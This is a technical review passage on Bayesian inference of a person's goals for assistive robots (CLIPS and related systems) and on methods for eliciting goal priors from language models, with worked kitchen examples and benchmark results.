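CLIPS developed from a model of an outside observer who watches a person and a robot and infers their shared goal. Because the goal is shared, the observer rightly treats both agents' actions as evidence. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) presented this earlier model, using the same gridworld as CLIPS, a uniform prior over goals, and curie to supply utterance probabilities.

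The researchers made 20 animated scenarios and showed them to 120 participants, half of whom also read the instruction that the person in the scenario gave at the start. The model's probabilities correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the researchers withheld the instruction from the model but not from the participants, the correlation was 0.87.

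The instruction mainly made the inference faster. Before anyone moved, the model gave the true goal a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it, which is chance among four gems. The probabilities were 0.65 and 0.55 midway through, and 0.99 and 0.98 at the end. The actions alone eventually revealed the goal, but by then the team had nearly finished and an assistant would have had little left to do.

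This model also uses the person's decision to speak as evidence about their goal. It assumes that people ask for help with probability 0.95 if their plan includes something worth asking for, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. In one scenario, the person could reach the green gem without help, so once they asked the robot to unlock the blue door, both the model and the human participants rated the green gem as an unlikely goal.

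### How well CLIPS inferred goals and helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 gridworld problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator where the goals include setting tables, preparing food and serving drinks. The gridworld has four possible goals, and each VirtualHome scenario has six or twelve. Ten of the VirtualHome problems have more than one instruction, but every gridworld problem has only one because more would have made the goal obvious.

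One hundred people each judged 15 of the gridworld problems, which gave 50 sets of ratings per problem. They ticked every gem they thought likely and chose which keys the robot should fetch or which doors it should open.

The researchers compared CLIPS with versions of itself that used only the instruction or only the actions. They also tested a literal listener, which uses a language model to infer the command from the instruction and carries it out without considering the person's goal. The table shows the version that carries out the command as efficiently as possible. Plan length is the number of steps needed to reach the goal, relative to the number CLIPS needs.

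| Method | Gridworld: probability of true goal | VirtualHome: probability of true goal | Gridworld: plan length | VirtualHome: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | – | – | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | – | – | – |

No method could give the true goal a probability of 1 in every problem, because in some problems several goals fit everything the person does and says. In one, the person asks for a yellow key while walking to a red one, and three gems remain plausible. CLIPS picks up the yellow key on the side where all three gems are. This is why its help was better than its goal inference. In the gridworld, 97 percent of the help it chose was correct, and it found 97 percent of the correct options, compared with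 83 and 85 percent for people.

The actions-only assistant scored low partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They wrote many of the problems so that the person's first moves would fit several goals, and in the main comparison each assistant stopped updating its posterior once the person had spoken, to match what the human raters had seen. When the researchers let the assistants keep updating, the actions-only version improved from 1.68 to 1.15 times CLIPS's original plan length in the gridworld, and from 1.30 to 1.03 in VirtualHome. CLIPS's own plan length rose to 1.12 times the original in VirtualHome, mainly because of one problem in which the assistant and the simulated person got stuck in a loop. Combining words with actions therefore helps most when the assistant must commit early.

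### GPT-4V and later direct judges

The comparison with GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, is now of historical interest. The model was given the rules, the instruction and the last frame of the animation, with no worked examples, and it scored 0.29, which is close to chance. When the request was "Can you pass me the red key?", its explanation was that someone who asks for a red key must want the red gem. Many of its errors came from misreading the map, such as making up labels for objects and misjudging which gems were behind which doors. Its failure therefore shows little about how well a language model could infer goals from a scene it had read correctly.

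More recent evidence comes from *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on HandMeThat v2. In this text-only benchmark, a simulated person carries out part of a household task and then makes a vague request. GPT-5, the strongest model, found the right object in 81 to 83 percent of episodes when the request was literal. When it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, its success rate fell to 18 percent, and it was 7 to 8 percent at the two hardest levels.

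GPT-5 is also no longer current, and each episode allowed only one attempt. The researchers ran no inverse planner on the same episodes, so the results aren't evidence that one would have done better. At the hardest level, the request stays ambiguous unless the assistant knows what people tend to prefer. A good goal prior could help there if the benchmark's preferences resemble those of real people.

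### Adding a language prior to CLIPS

CLIPS starts by giving every goal the same weight. To add a language prior, the designer would replace those equal weights with a language model's probabilities and leave everything else unchanged. The system would then use a language model for both the prior and the utterance likelihood.

Suppose someone in the kitchen says "Could you pass me the can?" The pasta plan includes three things the person might ask for: a saucepan, a colander and a can of tomatoes. The plan for the plants includes only the watering can. If the language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.03 after either command that involves a can, and almost zero after the others, the request has probability 0.01 under pasta (a third of 0.03) and 0.03 under plants. Tea needs no can, so assume a probability of 0.0001 for the request under tea. The person then takes a step toward the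 balcony, which has the same likelihoods as before, 0.8 under plants and 0.1 under each of the other two goals.

| | Pasta | Tea | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| after the request | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| after one step toward the balcony | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Language prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| after the request | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| after one step toward the balcony | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

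The assistant would bring the watering can as soon as the person spoke if it used the uniform prior, but with the language prior it would bring the tomatoes and switch to the watering can only after seeing the step. The request nearly eliminates tea under either prior, but the language prior makes pasta so much more likely than plants that the request can't reverse their order.

Such a prior would not be useful in the gridworld, but it might be in VirtualHome. The table-setting goals there differ in how many places the person wants, from one to four, and a language model told how many people live in the house could favour one of these goals before the person put down the first plate. But the researchers chose the goals for their test problems themselves, so a prior that fitted real households might not have improved the scores in the results table.

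### Limits and later systems

CLIPS evaluates every goal on a list, but nobody can list every goal a person might have at home. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues criticise Bayesian systems for depending on goal lists written by hand, and they describe CLIPS as part of newer work that addresses the problem. CLIPS accepts freely worded requests, but its goals still come from a list of at most 12. It also enumerates the possible commands, which limits how much a request can contain.

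Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also built much of the rest by hand. They wrote formal rules for both environments, decided which actions were salient and set the costs. In VirtualHome, general-purpose search was too slow or gave unstable estimates, so they derived their own formula for the remaining cost of reaching each goal. A new domain would require redoing all of this.

CLIPS never helped a real person, which is the greatest weakness in the evidence. The human raters judged recorded scenes, and only in the gridworld. The person receiving help was a program that followed a good joint plan for as long as the assistant was useful, and switched to working alone once the assistant's behaviour looked ten times more like random movement than like help. That program is close to the kind of planner that CLIPS assumes people to be, whereas real people hesitate and change their minds. Ying and colleagues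 had already noticed that a person standing idle for a few extra steps could disturb the inference in the 2023 model.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to spoken requests and a real robot. A language model first translates the transcript of a person's request into a task for the robot. If the translation is invalid or has a low probability, the system infers the person's goal from their actions and combines this with the language model's probabilities. In one demonstration, a person who has set out a bowl and milk asks for the cereal, and the speech recogniser transcribes the request as "Can you pass the CD box?" The robot still fetches the cereal. The system identified the right task in 74 percent of simulated trials, compared with 80 percent for people, and in 83 percent of 36 videos of a person preparing breakfast, compared with 100 percent for people.

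CLIPS uses the language model to estimate the probability of the words given a plan, while *SIFToM* uses it to estimate the probability of a task given the words. Ying and colleagues call the second probability a likelihood, but by Bayes' rule it already includes a prior over tasks. If the language model assigns a higher probability to requests for cereal than to requests for coffee, that difference affects the result even though nobody specified it. A designer who then added a language prior over the same tasks would count the prior twice.

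Other systems have changed the likelihood itself. *QuickLAP* (2025) learns a person's preferences from spoken comments and physical corrections. Its language models estimate which features of the task a comment is about and how the person's preferences regarding them should shift. The system treats those estimates as the observation, instead of scoring the sentence itself. This avoids depending on the exact wording, but any misreading enters the calculation as evidence.

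Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, replaced the planner with a language model. A person and a robot build a structure together, and each sees a different picture of how it should look. For every picture the person might have, the model predicts what the person would do, and a further query rates how well the predictions match what they did. This avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate goal, but it relies on language models for the action likelihood, where the effect of a consistent bias grows with each observation. The system needed fewer steps than a version without goal inference, and the people who worked with it trusted it more. Unlike the CLIPS evaluation, this one had real participants, but only five, all graduate students.

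Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who include CLIPS's lead author, replaced the fixed list with intentions that a language model proposes in plain language. The model also rates how well each intention fits the conversation. Unlike CLIPS, the system can ask a question when the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. But it has no separately specified prior and no planner to calculate what the person would do under each intention, so it shares the drawbacks of a direct judgement.

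## Getting a probability distribution over goals from a language model

To build a language prior, a designer has to turn a language model's output into a probability distribution over the candidate goals. The procedure for doing this is called elicitation, and it includes the prompt, the part of the output that the designer reads, and the arithmetic that converts that part into probabilities. Different procedures can produce very different probabilities. In one experiment described below, the same model gave an option a probability of 0.70 under one procedure and 1.00 under another.

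### What to put in the prompt

The prompt should describe the situation before the person acted, including the place, the time, the objects within reach and any known habits. For the kitchen, it could read: "It is seven on a Tuesday evening in June. Someone has just come home to a small flat and is standing in the kitchen. There is pasta, tea, a kettle and a saucepan, and there are potted plants on the balcony. This person cooks on most weekdays." Including habits doesn't count the observed actions twice, because habits come from actions on other days. The objects should be listed with care, because mentioning a watering can but no kettle can bias the model toward one goal.

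Besides the person's actions, the prompt should leave out the assistant's possible next actions and how bad a mistake would be, since neither affects what the person wants. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a template that contains only the evidence and the event in question, runs it in five separate contexts, and averages the five probabilities.

The designer then has at least six ways to get the numbers:

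| Procedure | What the designer reads | Access needed | Queries for three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring descriptions | Probability of each goal description as text | Token probabilities for text the designer supplies | 3, or more with paraphrases |
| Option letters | Probability of A, B or C as the next token | Next-token probabilities | 1 per ordering |
| Stated distribution | Numbers in the model's answer | Text only | 1 per repeat |
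| Repeated sampling | How often the model names each goal | Text only | Often hundreds |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two goals is likelier, and by how much | Text only | 6, with each pair in both orders |
| Iterated in-context learning | Answers at the end of many chains | Text, plus a likelihood function | 1,200 with the original settings |

### Scoring descriptions and merging paraphrases

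Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. To score a goal, the designer gives the model the scene followed by "The person wants to", adds a description such as "make tea", and multiplies the probabilities of the description's tokens. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent. Dividing each goal's product by the sum of the products for all the goals gives a probability distribution over the goals.

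*If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) points out that such scores are deterministic for a fixed model but penalise long descriptions. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so "water the plants on the balcony" scores lower than "water the plants", although the goal is the same.

Paraphrases cause a second problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that different wordings of one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a limited amount of probability. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete continuations of the kitchen prompt:

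| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| make pasta | 0.28 |
| cook some pasta | 0.14 |
| make tea | 0.05 |
| brew a cup of tea | 0.07 |
| put the kettle on for tea | 0.03 |
| water the plants | 0.03 |
| anything else | 0.40 |

A designer who scores only "make pasta", "make tea" and "water the plants" gets 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08 after rescaling. Tea's share is too low because the model spreads its probability over more phrasings. If the designer adds up the paraphrases of each goal first, the totals are 0.42, 0.15 and 0.03, which rescale to the earlier 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Scoring only one phrasing per goal doubles the odds of pasta against tea, from 2.8 to 5.6, and watching the person fetch water would never correct that error.

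The designer can merge paraphrases by writing several descriptions of each goal and adding their probabilities, or by sampling many continuations and sorting them by meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses the second method on stories, giving each generated story a semantic label before measuring how varied the stories are.

The usual length correction divides the summed log probability by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking the square root of a two-token score and the cube root of a three-token score. With one token per word, the scores of "make pasta", "make tea" and "water the plants" become 0.53, 0.22 and 0.31, or 0.50, 0.21 and 0.29 after rescaling. Watering the plants is now more probable than making tea only because its description has three words instead of two. Length correction may help to pick the best of several answers, but the corrected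 scores are no longer the model's probabilities. Writing descriptions of similar length and form is safer.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, dividing each option's probability by its probability under a neutral prompt for the same task. This improved multiple-choice accuracy for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but it removes too much for a goal prior. If people often make pasta on any evening, pasta's probability under the neutral prompt will partly reflect that habit, and dividing by it discards a base rate that the prior should include.

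*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change which option comes first if the total probability of all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the kitchen example, the strings other than the three scored descriptions have a total probability of 0.64 and the gap is 0.23, so the top option isn't guaranteed to stay the same. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only which option comes first, and an assistant also needs the right odds.

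### Option letters and option order

The designer can instead list the goals as options A, B and C, ask for a letter, and read the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. This removes the length problem and most of the paraphrase problem. Paraphrases still cause trouble if the list contains both "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea", because the model may split the probability of making tea between them or give each as much as it would give one alone. The designer should merge them before asking.

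The order of the options can also shift the result. Suppose a model would give the goals 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 without any bias, but the first option on the list gets 1.5 times the weight it should:

| First on the list | Pasta | Tea | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Tea | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Plants | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The odds of pasta against tea are 4.2 to 1 when pasta is listed first and 1.9 to 1 when tea is. Rotating the list so that every goal takes every position, then averaging the probabilities, nearly restores the original numbers. Averaging their logarithms instead and then rescaling restores them exactly, because each goal receives the extra weight once. Real order effects are less regular, but rotation still prevents any one goal from getting the extra weight every time.

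Even when the options are ordered fairly, letter probabilities tend to be too extreme. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), they are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real human opinions are. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose among options according to stated probabilities. In some cases, the model's top option was more than a million times as probable as the next one.

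### Stated distributions and repeated samples

The next two procedures need only the model's text output. The designer can ask the model for a probability for every goal, with the probabilities summing to one, or ask it many times to name a single goal and count how often it names each one.

Counting sampled answers works badly with most current models, even though they produce text by random sampling. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Across five such tasks, descriptions put 0.03 of the probability in the wrong place on average, while every method that asked for one sample per call misplaced at least 0.43.

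The prompts already stated the target, so an accurate description required little more than copying. The test on 100 opinion-survey questions was harder because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Using one description per question misplaced 0.22 of the probability relative to real survey answers, while collecting answers from 100 simulated respondents misplaced 0.46.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found a similar contrast with choices that more closely resemble goals. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, with 300 airports to choose from. At a low temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), all 300 calls returned Chicago O'Hare. At a high temperature, O'Hare's share fell only to 97 percent, and Chicago's other airport took the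 rest. When asked once for a full distribution, the model gave one covering about 35 destinations. Huang and colleagues had no data on real travellers, so the broader distribution isn't necessarily more accurate.

Models trained on human behaviour are an exception. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared both procedures with human data on nine tasks and found that most general-purpose models did better with stated distributions, while models trained for behavioural science tended to do better with repeated sampling. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when the researchers sampled from it and last when they asked it to state the distribution.

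If the kitchen assistant's model returned "make pasta" in every call, tea and plants would get a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Even samples drawn from the correct distribution can miss a rare goal. If the plants have a probability of 0.05, they will be absent from a set of 20 samples 36 percent of the time. Adding one to every goal's count before converting the counts to probabilities avoids the zero.

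In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Jhang reviews earlier findings that models' stated confidence is mostly a multiple of 5 percent and that their confidences for several candidate answers often add up to more than 100 percent. Rescaling a stated distribution makes it sum to 100 percent, but it can't recover a small probability that the model has rounded to zero.

In Jhang's experiments, models estimated the probability of everyday hypotheses. In all 15 model configurations, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extremes, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most configurations, it also made the estimates less responsive to new information. That matters little for a prior, because the prompt leaves out the person's actions.

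It also helps to ask about all the goals together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found strong evidence that models' probabilities contradict one another when each question covers a single event. The extent of the contradiction depends on the prompt and the elicitation method, even when the events stay the same.

### Pairs of goals

Pairwise comparison asks which of two goals is more likely, and with what probability. The designer can then look for one distribution that fits all the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores:

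P(i is chosen over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

With the kitchen prior, pasta should beat tea with probability 0.74 and plants with probability 0.93, and tea should beat plants with probability 0.83. A model's answers can also be checked against each other, because the odds multiply. The odds are 2.8 for pasta against tea and 5 for tea against plants, so they should be 14 for pasta against plants. If a model outputs 2.8 and 5 for the first two pairs but 3 for the third, at least one of its answers is wrong.

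The typical failure is to use only the model's choices. If the model picks pasta over tea in all of 50 calls, the choices show which goal ranks higher, but the best-fitting odds are infinite. The designer therefore needs a stated probability or token probabilities for each pair, and has to ask about each pair in both orders. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three goals to 190 for twenty.

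### Iterated in-context learning

In the procedures so far, the researcher asks the model for the prior directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recover it from a chain of ordinary predictions, a method psychologists had already used with people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in a fresh prompt, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each and took the distribution of final answers as the model's prior over lifespans.

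The mathematics behind this is Gibbs sampling, a way to sample from a joint distribution by drawing each variable in turn given the other. Let h be the hypothesis (the lifespan) and d the data (the current age). Each round has two steps:

h is drawn from P(h | d), which is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h)

d is drawn from P(d | h)

The model performs the first step and the program performs the second. If the model samples from its posterior and the program uses the likelihood that the model assumes, the values of h follow the prior P(h) after enough rounds, whatever the starting age. In tests on six everyday quantities, including film lengths and baking times, the most common values matched those from human experiments, but the full distributions sometimes differed.

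The method depends on the model sampling from its posterior, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how the results can mislead when it doesn't. In the coin version of the task, a model sees how many of 10 flips came up heads and predicts the number in 100 more. Zhu and Griffiths had found that GPT-4's chains ended near 0 or 100 percent heads, which would imply a prior that coins are almost completely biased. Cui and Yu point out that a model without that prior could produce the same result by repeating the observed proportion. Chance moves the proportion up and down until all 10 flips are heads or all are tails, and then the chain can't leave that value.

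To check, they start the chains from different values. A true prior should come out the same each time, but GPT-4o-mini's coin results depended on the starting value. Every model they tested passed the check for life expectancy.

To use the method for goals, the program would draw an invented first step from the Boltzmann likelihood of the current goal, ask the language model what the person wants, and repeat with the answer. The invented steps don't bias the result, because the chain averages over them. But the result would be wrong if the model always gave the most probable goal instead of sampling. With the kitchen prior, pasta is the most probable goal after a step in any direction. Even after a step toward the balcony, its probability is 0.52, compared with 0.30 for the plants. Every chain would therefore end at pasta, wherever it started. The result would pass Cui and Yu's check but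 give pasta a prior of 1.00 instead of 0.70. For a short list of goals, the method takes many queries and offers little that a direct question doesn't.

### Why post-trained models give narrower distributions

A base model learns to predict text written by many people, so it does best when its probabilities roughly match how often they write each continuation. In post-training, developers instead teach the model to give good answers, first with examples, often from only a few sources, then with judgements of which answers are better, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A model asked for someone's goal can score well by always giving the most typical one, and nothing in this training rewards it for naming a less common goal 5 percent of the time.

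Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three small open models on five sampling tasks. On average, the base versions misplaced about 0.20 of the probability, while the post-trained versions misplaced between 0.34 and 0.54. In OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive post-training stages. Extra training on text without instructions did not raise the error in this way. The base models were not good samplers either, and on one task the post-trained Llama model did better than its base.

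In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of answers from 13 versions of the Olmo 3 model across 15 tasks. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety in meaning. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average, so training on example answers and preferences appears to cause most of the loss. Turning off step-by-step reasoning did not restore the variety. Some of the loss is an improvement, because post-training removes wrong answers, but correct answers also became less varied on the tasks with checkable answers.

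These results concern models that give one answer at a time, so a base model is the better choice for scoring descriptions or counting samples. CLIPS uses base models to score utterances for a similar reason. A post-trained model may still describe a broad distribution well, as Jang and colleagues found. A strong post-trained model is the better choice for stating a distribution directly, because the task requires following instructions and producing usable numbers.

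### Whether the methods agree

If a model had a single prior, every sound procedure would recover it, but the airport and survey experiments show that stated distributions often differ greatly from repeated samples. Stated probabilities match decisions much more closely, at least in capable models.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), tested whether the probability a language model states contains everything the model uses to decide. If it does, someone who already knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the model's decision. On four medical diagnosis tasks, they gave each model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate context, they gave the same details and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

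Every combination of model and task failed this test, so the stated probabilities left out some information that affected the decisions, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5 to 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Except for Llama, rewording the question to mention how the answer would be scored changed the probabilities only slightly more than repeating the same question did.

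Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. The language models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and models whose probabilities matched their decisions well were not necessarily consistent. In the kitchen example, suppose pasta has probability 0.80 when the person is alone and 0.40 when there are guests, and the person is alone on 75 percent of evenings. The overall probability of pasta must then be 0.70. If a model gives 0.55 instead, its probabilities are inconsistent, even if each one seems reasonable.

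*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) extended the comparison to 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The questions included numerical probabilities, verbal scales, decisions and bets. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, predicted the answers to held-out questions, ranking cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Numerical probabilities measured this underlying number relatively well, especially in capable models.

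None of the 16 questions asked the model to name one outcome at random, so the results don't conflict with the failures of repeated sampling. The results also don't mean that every question gives the same probability. In weaker models, different questions could rank cases similarly but imply different probabilities, which matters because a goal prior uses the probabilities themselves.

A language model can give consistent answers and still disagree with another model. In Huang and colleagues' study, the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave the same top destination for only 30 percent of traveller profiles. Changing the model generally altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did, although the difference between these two models was about as large as the largest prompt effects. Shuffling the list of airports or rewording the question changed summary measures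 of the distribution by only about 10 percent.

### Evidence about goals in particular

Almost all of these comparisons used quantities other than goals, such as survey answers, diagnoses and lifespans. Huang and colleagues came closest to household goals, with choices of destinations, restaurants and products. In their LAIP system, Gelpí and colleagues elicited a prior over which restaurant a person wants, but they did not compare elicitation methods.

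Other work on goals usually also shows the language model the agent's behaviour, so it measures a posterior. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model scores a list of possible goals after seeing part of a plan for stacking blocks. After one uninformative action, it often gives every goal the same score. Equal scores are sensible for arbitrary arrangements of blocks, but they provide no evidence about how the model would score goals in a kitchen, where some goals are more common than others.

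*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) has models choose a wearer's goal from several options. In one case, a person looks at their laundry and checks a coin purse, and the right answer is to search for a laundromat. The benchmark measures accuracy, and the description already includes the action that reveals the goal. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) infer a person's goal from what they say and do, without a fixed list of goals.

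### A recipe

For a household assistant with a strong post-trained model and a short list of goals, the evidence favours a stated distribution:

1. Describe the place, time, objects and known habits at the starting moment, and leave out everything the person has done since.
2. List the goals in short phrases of similar form. Merge paraphrases, and add "something else" as an option.
3. In a fresh context, ask on how many of 1,000 such evenings the person would have each goal. Counts out of 1,000 leave room for small probabilities that the model might otherwise round to zero. Divide by the total so that the results sum to one.
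4. Repeat this at least five times with different wordings, rotating the list so that every goal takes every position equally often.
5. Replace any zero with a small value such as 0.001, then average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale. Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, recommends this kind of average because combining several priors before a Bayesian update gives the same posterior as combining them afterwards. Without the small value, a single zero would eliminate a goal.
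6. Put the same questions to a second model. If its distribution is very different, use a flatter prior or collect data from the household.
7. Record the model, its version and the prompt along with the numbers, since a new version may give a different prior.

The "something else" option needs a minimum probability, because a model given a list of plausible goals may assign it almost no probability. There is no established value for this minimum, and the right one depends on how complete the list is. With a minimum of 0.10, the kitchen prior becomes 0.63 for pasta, 0.225 for tea, 0.045 for the plants and 0.10 for "something else".

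The reserve also needs a likelihood. A simple choice is to treat the three possible moves as equally likely under an unlisted goal, so a step toward the balcony has probability 1/3. After one such step, the posterior is 0.41 for pasta, 0.15 for tea, 0.23 for the plants and 0.22 for something else. The reserve has more than doubled because the step is unlikely if the goal is pasta or tea, and the plants had a low prior probability.

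## Goals that are not listed in advance

The "something else" option reserves probability for a goal that the designer left off the list, but it doesn't identify that goal. If someone goes to the balcony for the laundry, an assistant whose list contains only pasta, tea and plants can at best conclude that it doesn't know how to help. To do better, it has to add goals to the list as it watches the person.

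Most systems work from a list of goals fixed in advance. *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a method for learning to recognise goals from examples of behaviour, calls this the standard formulation in much of the field. Its own method trains a separate model of behaviour for every goal, so adding a goal requires more training.

### Why evidence can't recover a missing goal

Leaving a goal off the list is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. With even a very small prior, a goal can still become the more probable one. Suppose the laundry has a prior of 0.001 and the plants 0.05, so the odds are 1 to 50 against the laundry. If the person then picks up the laundry basket, which is 80 times as probable for someone who wants the laundry as for someone who wants the plants, the odds become 80 to 50 in favour of the laundry.

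A longer list helps, but the assistant has to work out what the person would do under each goal, so the computation grows with the list. The list can grow very quickly when goals are combinations of items. Someone who may want any selection from 20 items on a tray has more than a million possible goals.

### Proposing a goal and believing it

An assistant that can't weigh every goal can use a language model, or a simpler program, to propose a few after each action. A proposal is not evidence for the goal, so the assistant corrects for how likely the goal was to be proposed, using the weight introduced earlier for proposal distributions, called the importance weight. This is the joint probability of the goal and all the actions so far (prior times likelihood) divided by Q, the probability that the proposer names the goal after seeing the latest action.

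Suppose the proposer sees one step toward the balcony and makes 100 proposals, 80 of them for the plants:

| | Pasta | Tea | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals out of 100 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Joint probability | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Weight of each proposal | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Total weight, rescaled | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Result without dividing by Q | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

The weights recover the correct posterior from a badly biased proposer. Without the division, the goal involving the plants gets a posterior probability of 0.73 instead of 0.30. An assistant can also avoid the bias by merging repeated proposals and counting each distinct goal's joint probability once.

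Neither method helps when a goal is never proposed, and a goal whose proposal probability Q is zero will be missing no matter how many proposals the assistant requests.

### Block Words: guessing a word from stacked blocks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this approach in Block Words, a game in which observers guess the word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Earlier versions of the game gave observers a list of 5 to 20 words. In this version, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed 145 to 807 words depending on the scenario.

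Their algorithm extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search and keeps at most N words in mind. After each action, it goes through four steps:

1. Propose N new words that would complete something the agent has started.
2. Simulate how an agent spelling each new word would have planned from the very first move, and compute the word's importance weight.
3. Multiply the weights of the words it already had by the probability of the latest action.
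4. Draw N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merge duplicates.

The proposer first checks the tower the agent has just added to and completes it if it resembles part of a word. Otherwise, the proposer checks whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath, and tries to use that block. Failing that, it completes a tower chosen at random.

In one example, the agent puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, and the proposer generates "pink". The agent then puts *t* on top of *p*. Someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to bury the *p*, so inverse planning gives "pink" a low weight, even though "ink" is still in place and "pink" looks like a natural completion. The resampling step then drops "pink".

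The researchers wrote 16 scenarios of four types. In the first type, completing the latest tower is enough to guess the word. In the second, some completions would be irrational given the earlier moves. The third consists of garden paths, where the opening moves suggest a wrong word, and the fourth has long or uncommon words. One hundred people took part, and 50 saw each scenario. They could add and delete guesses at every pause, and the researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n. They discarded 36 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses, and another 139 because the participants added guesses but never deleted any.

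They compared the algorithm with exact inference over every possible word and with the proposer alone, which guesses without checking whether the actions make sense. They measured similarity to people as the overlap between two distributions divided by their union, so identical distributions score 1. The algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, exact inference 0.31 and the proposer alone 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. These gaps are small. The difference was clearest in the scenarios with irrational completions, where people and the algorithm were both considerably more accurate than the proposer alone. In one, the agent stacks *m* on *f*, which makes "take" more likely than "make" or "fake", and only the proposer failed to infer this.

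The next table shows how often the methods were right and how long they took, using the more accurate of two planners:

| Method | Words kept | Probability of true word | Standard deviation across runs | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | All | 0.186 | 0 | 38 |
| Proposals with inverse planning | 2 | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.3 |
| Proposals with inverse planning | 20 | 0.204 | 0.080 | 2.1 |
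| Proposals alone | 20 | 0.147 | 0.052 | 0.001 |

The algorithm's small lead over exact inference probably doesn't reflect better reasoning, because averaging the probability of the true word favours methods that concentrate on a few candidates, and the researchers designed the scenarios by hand. The saving in time is the stronger result. However, two words are too few for an assistant, because the results vary too much between runs for a single run to be reliable.

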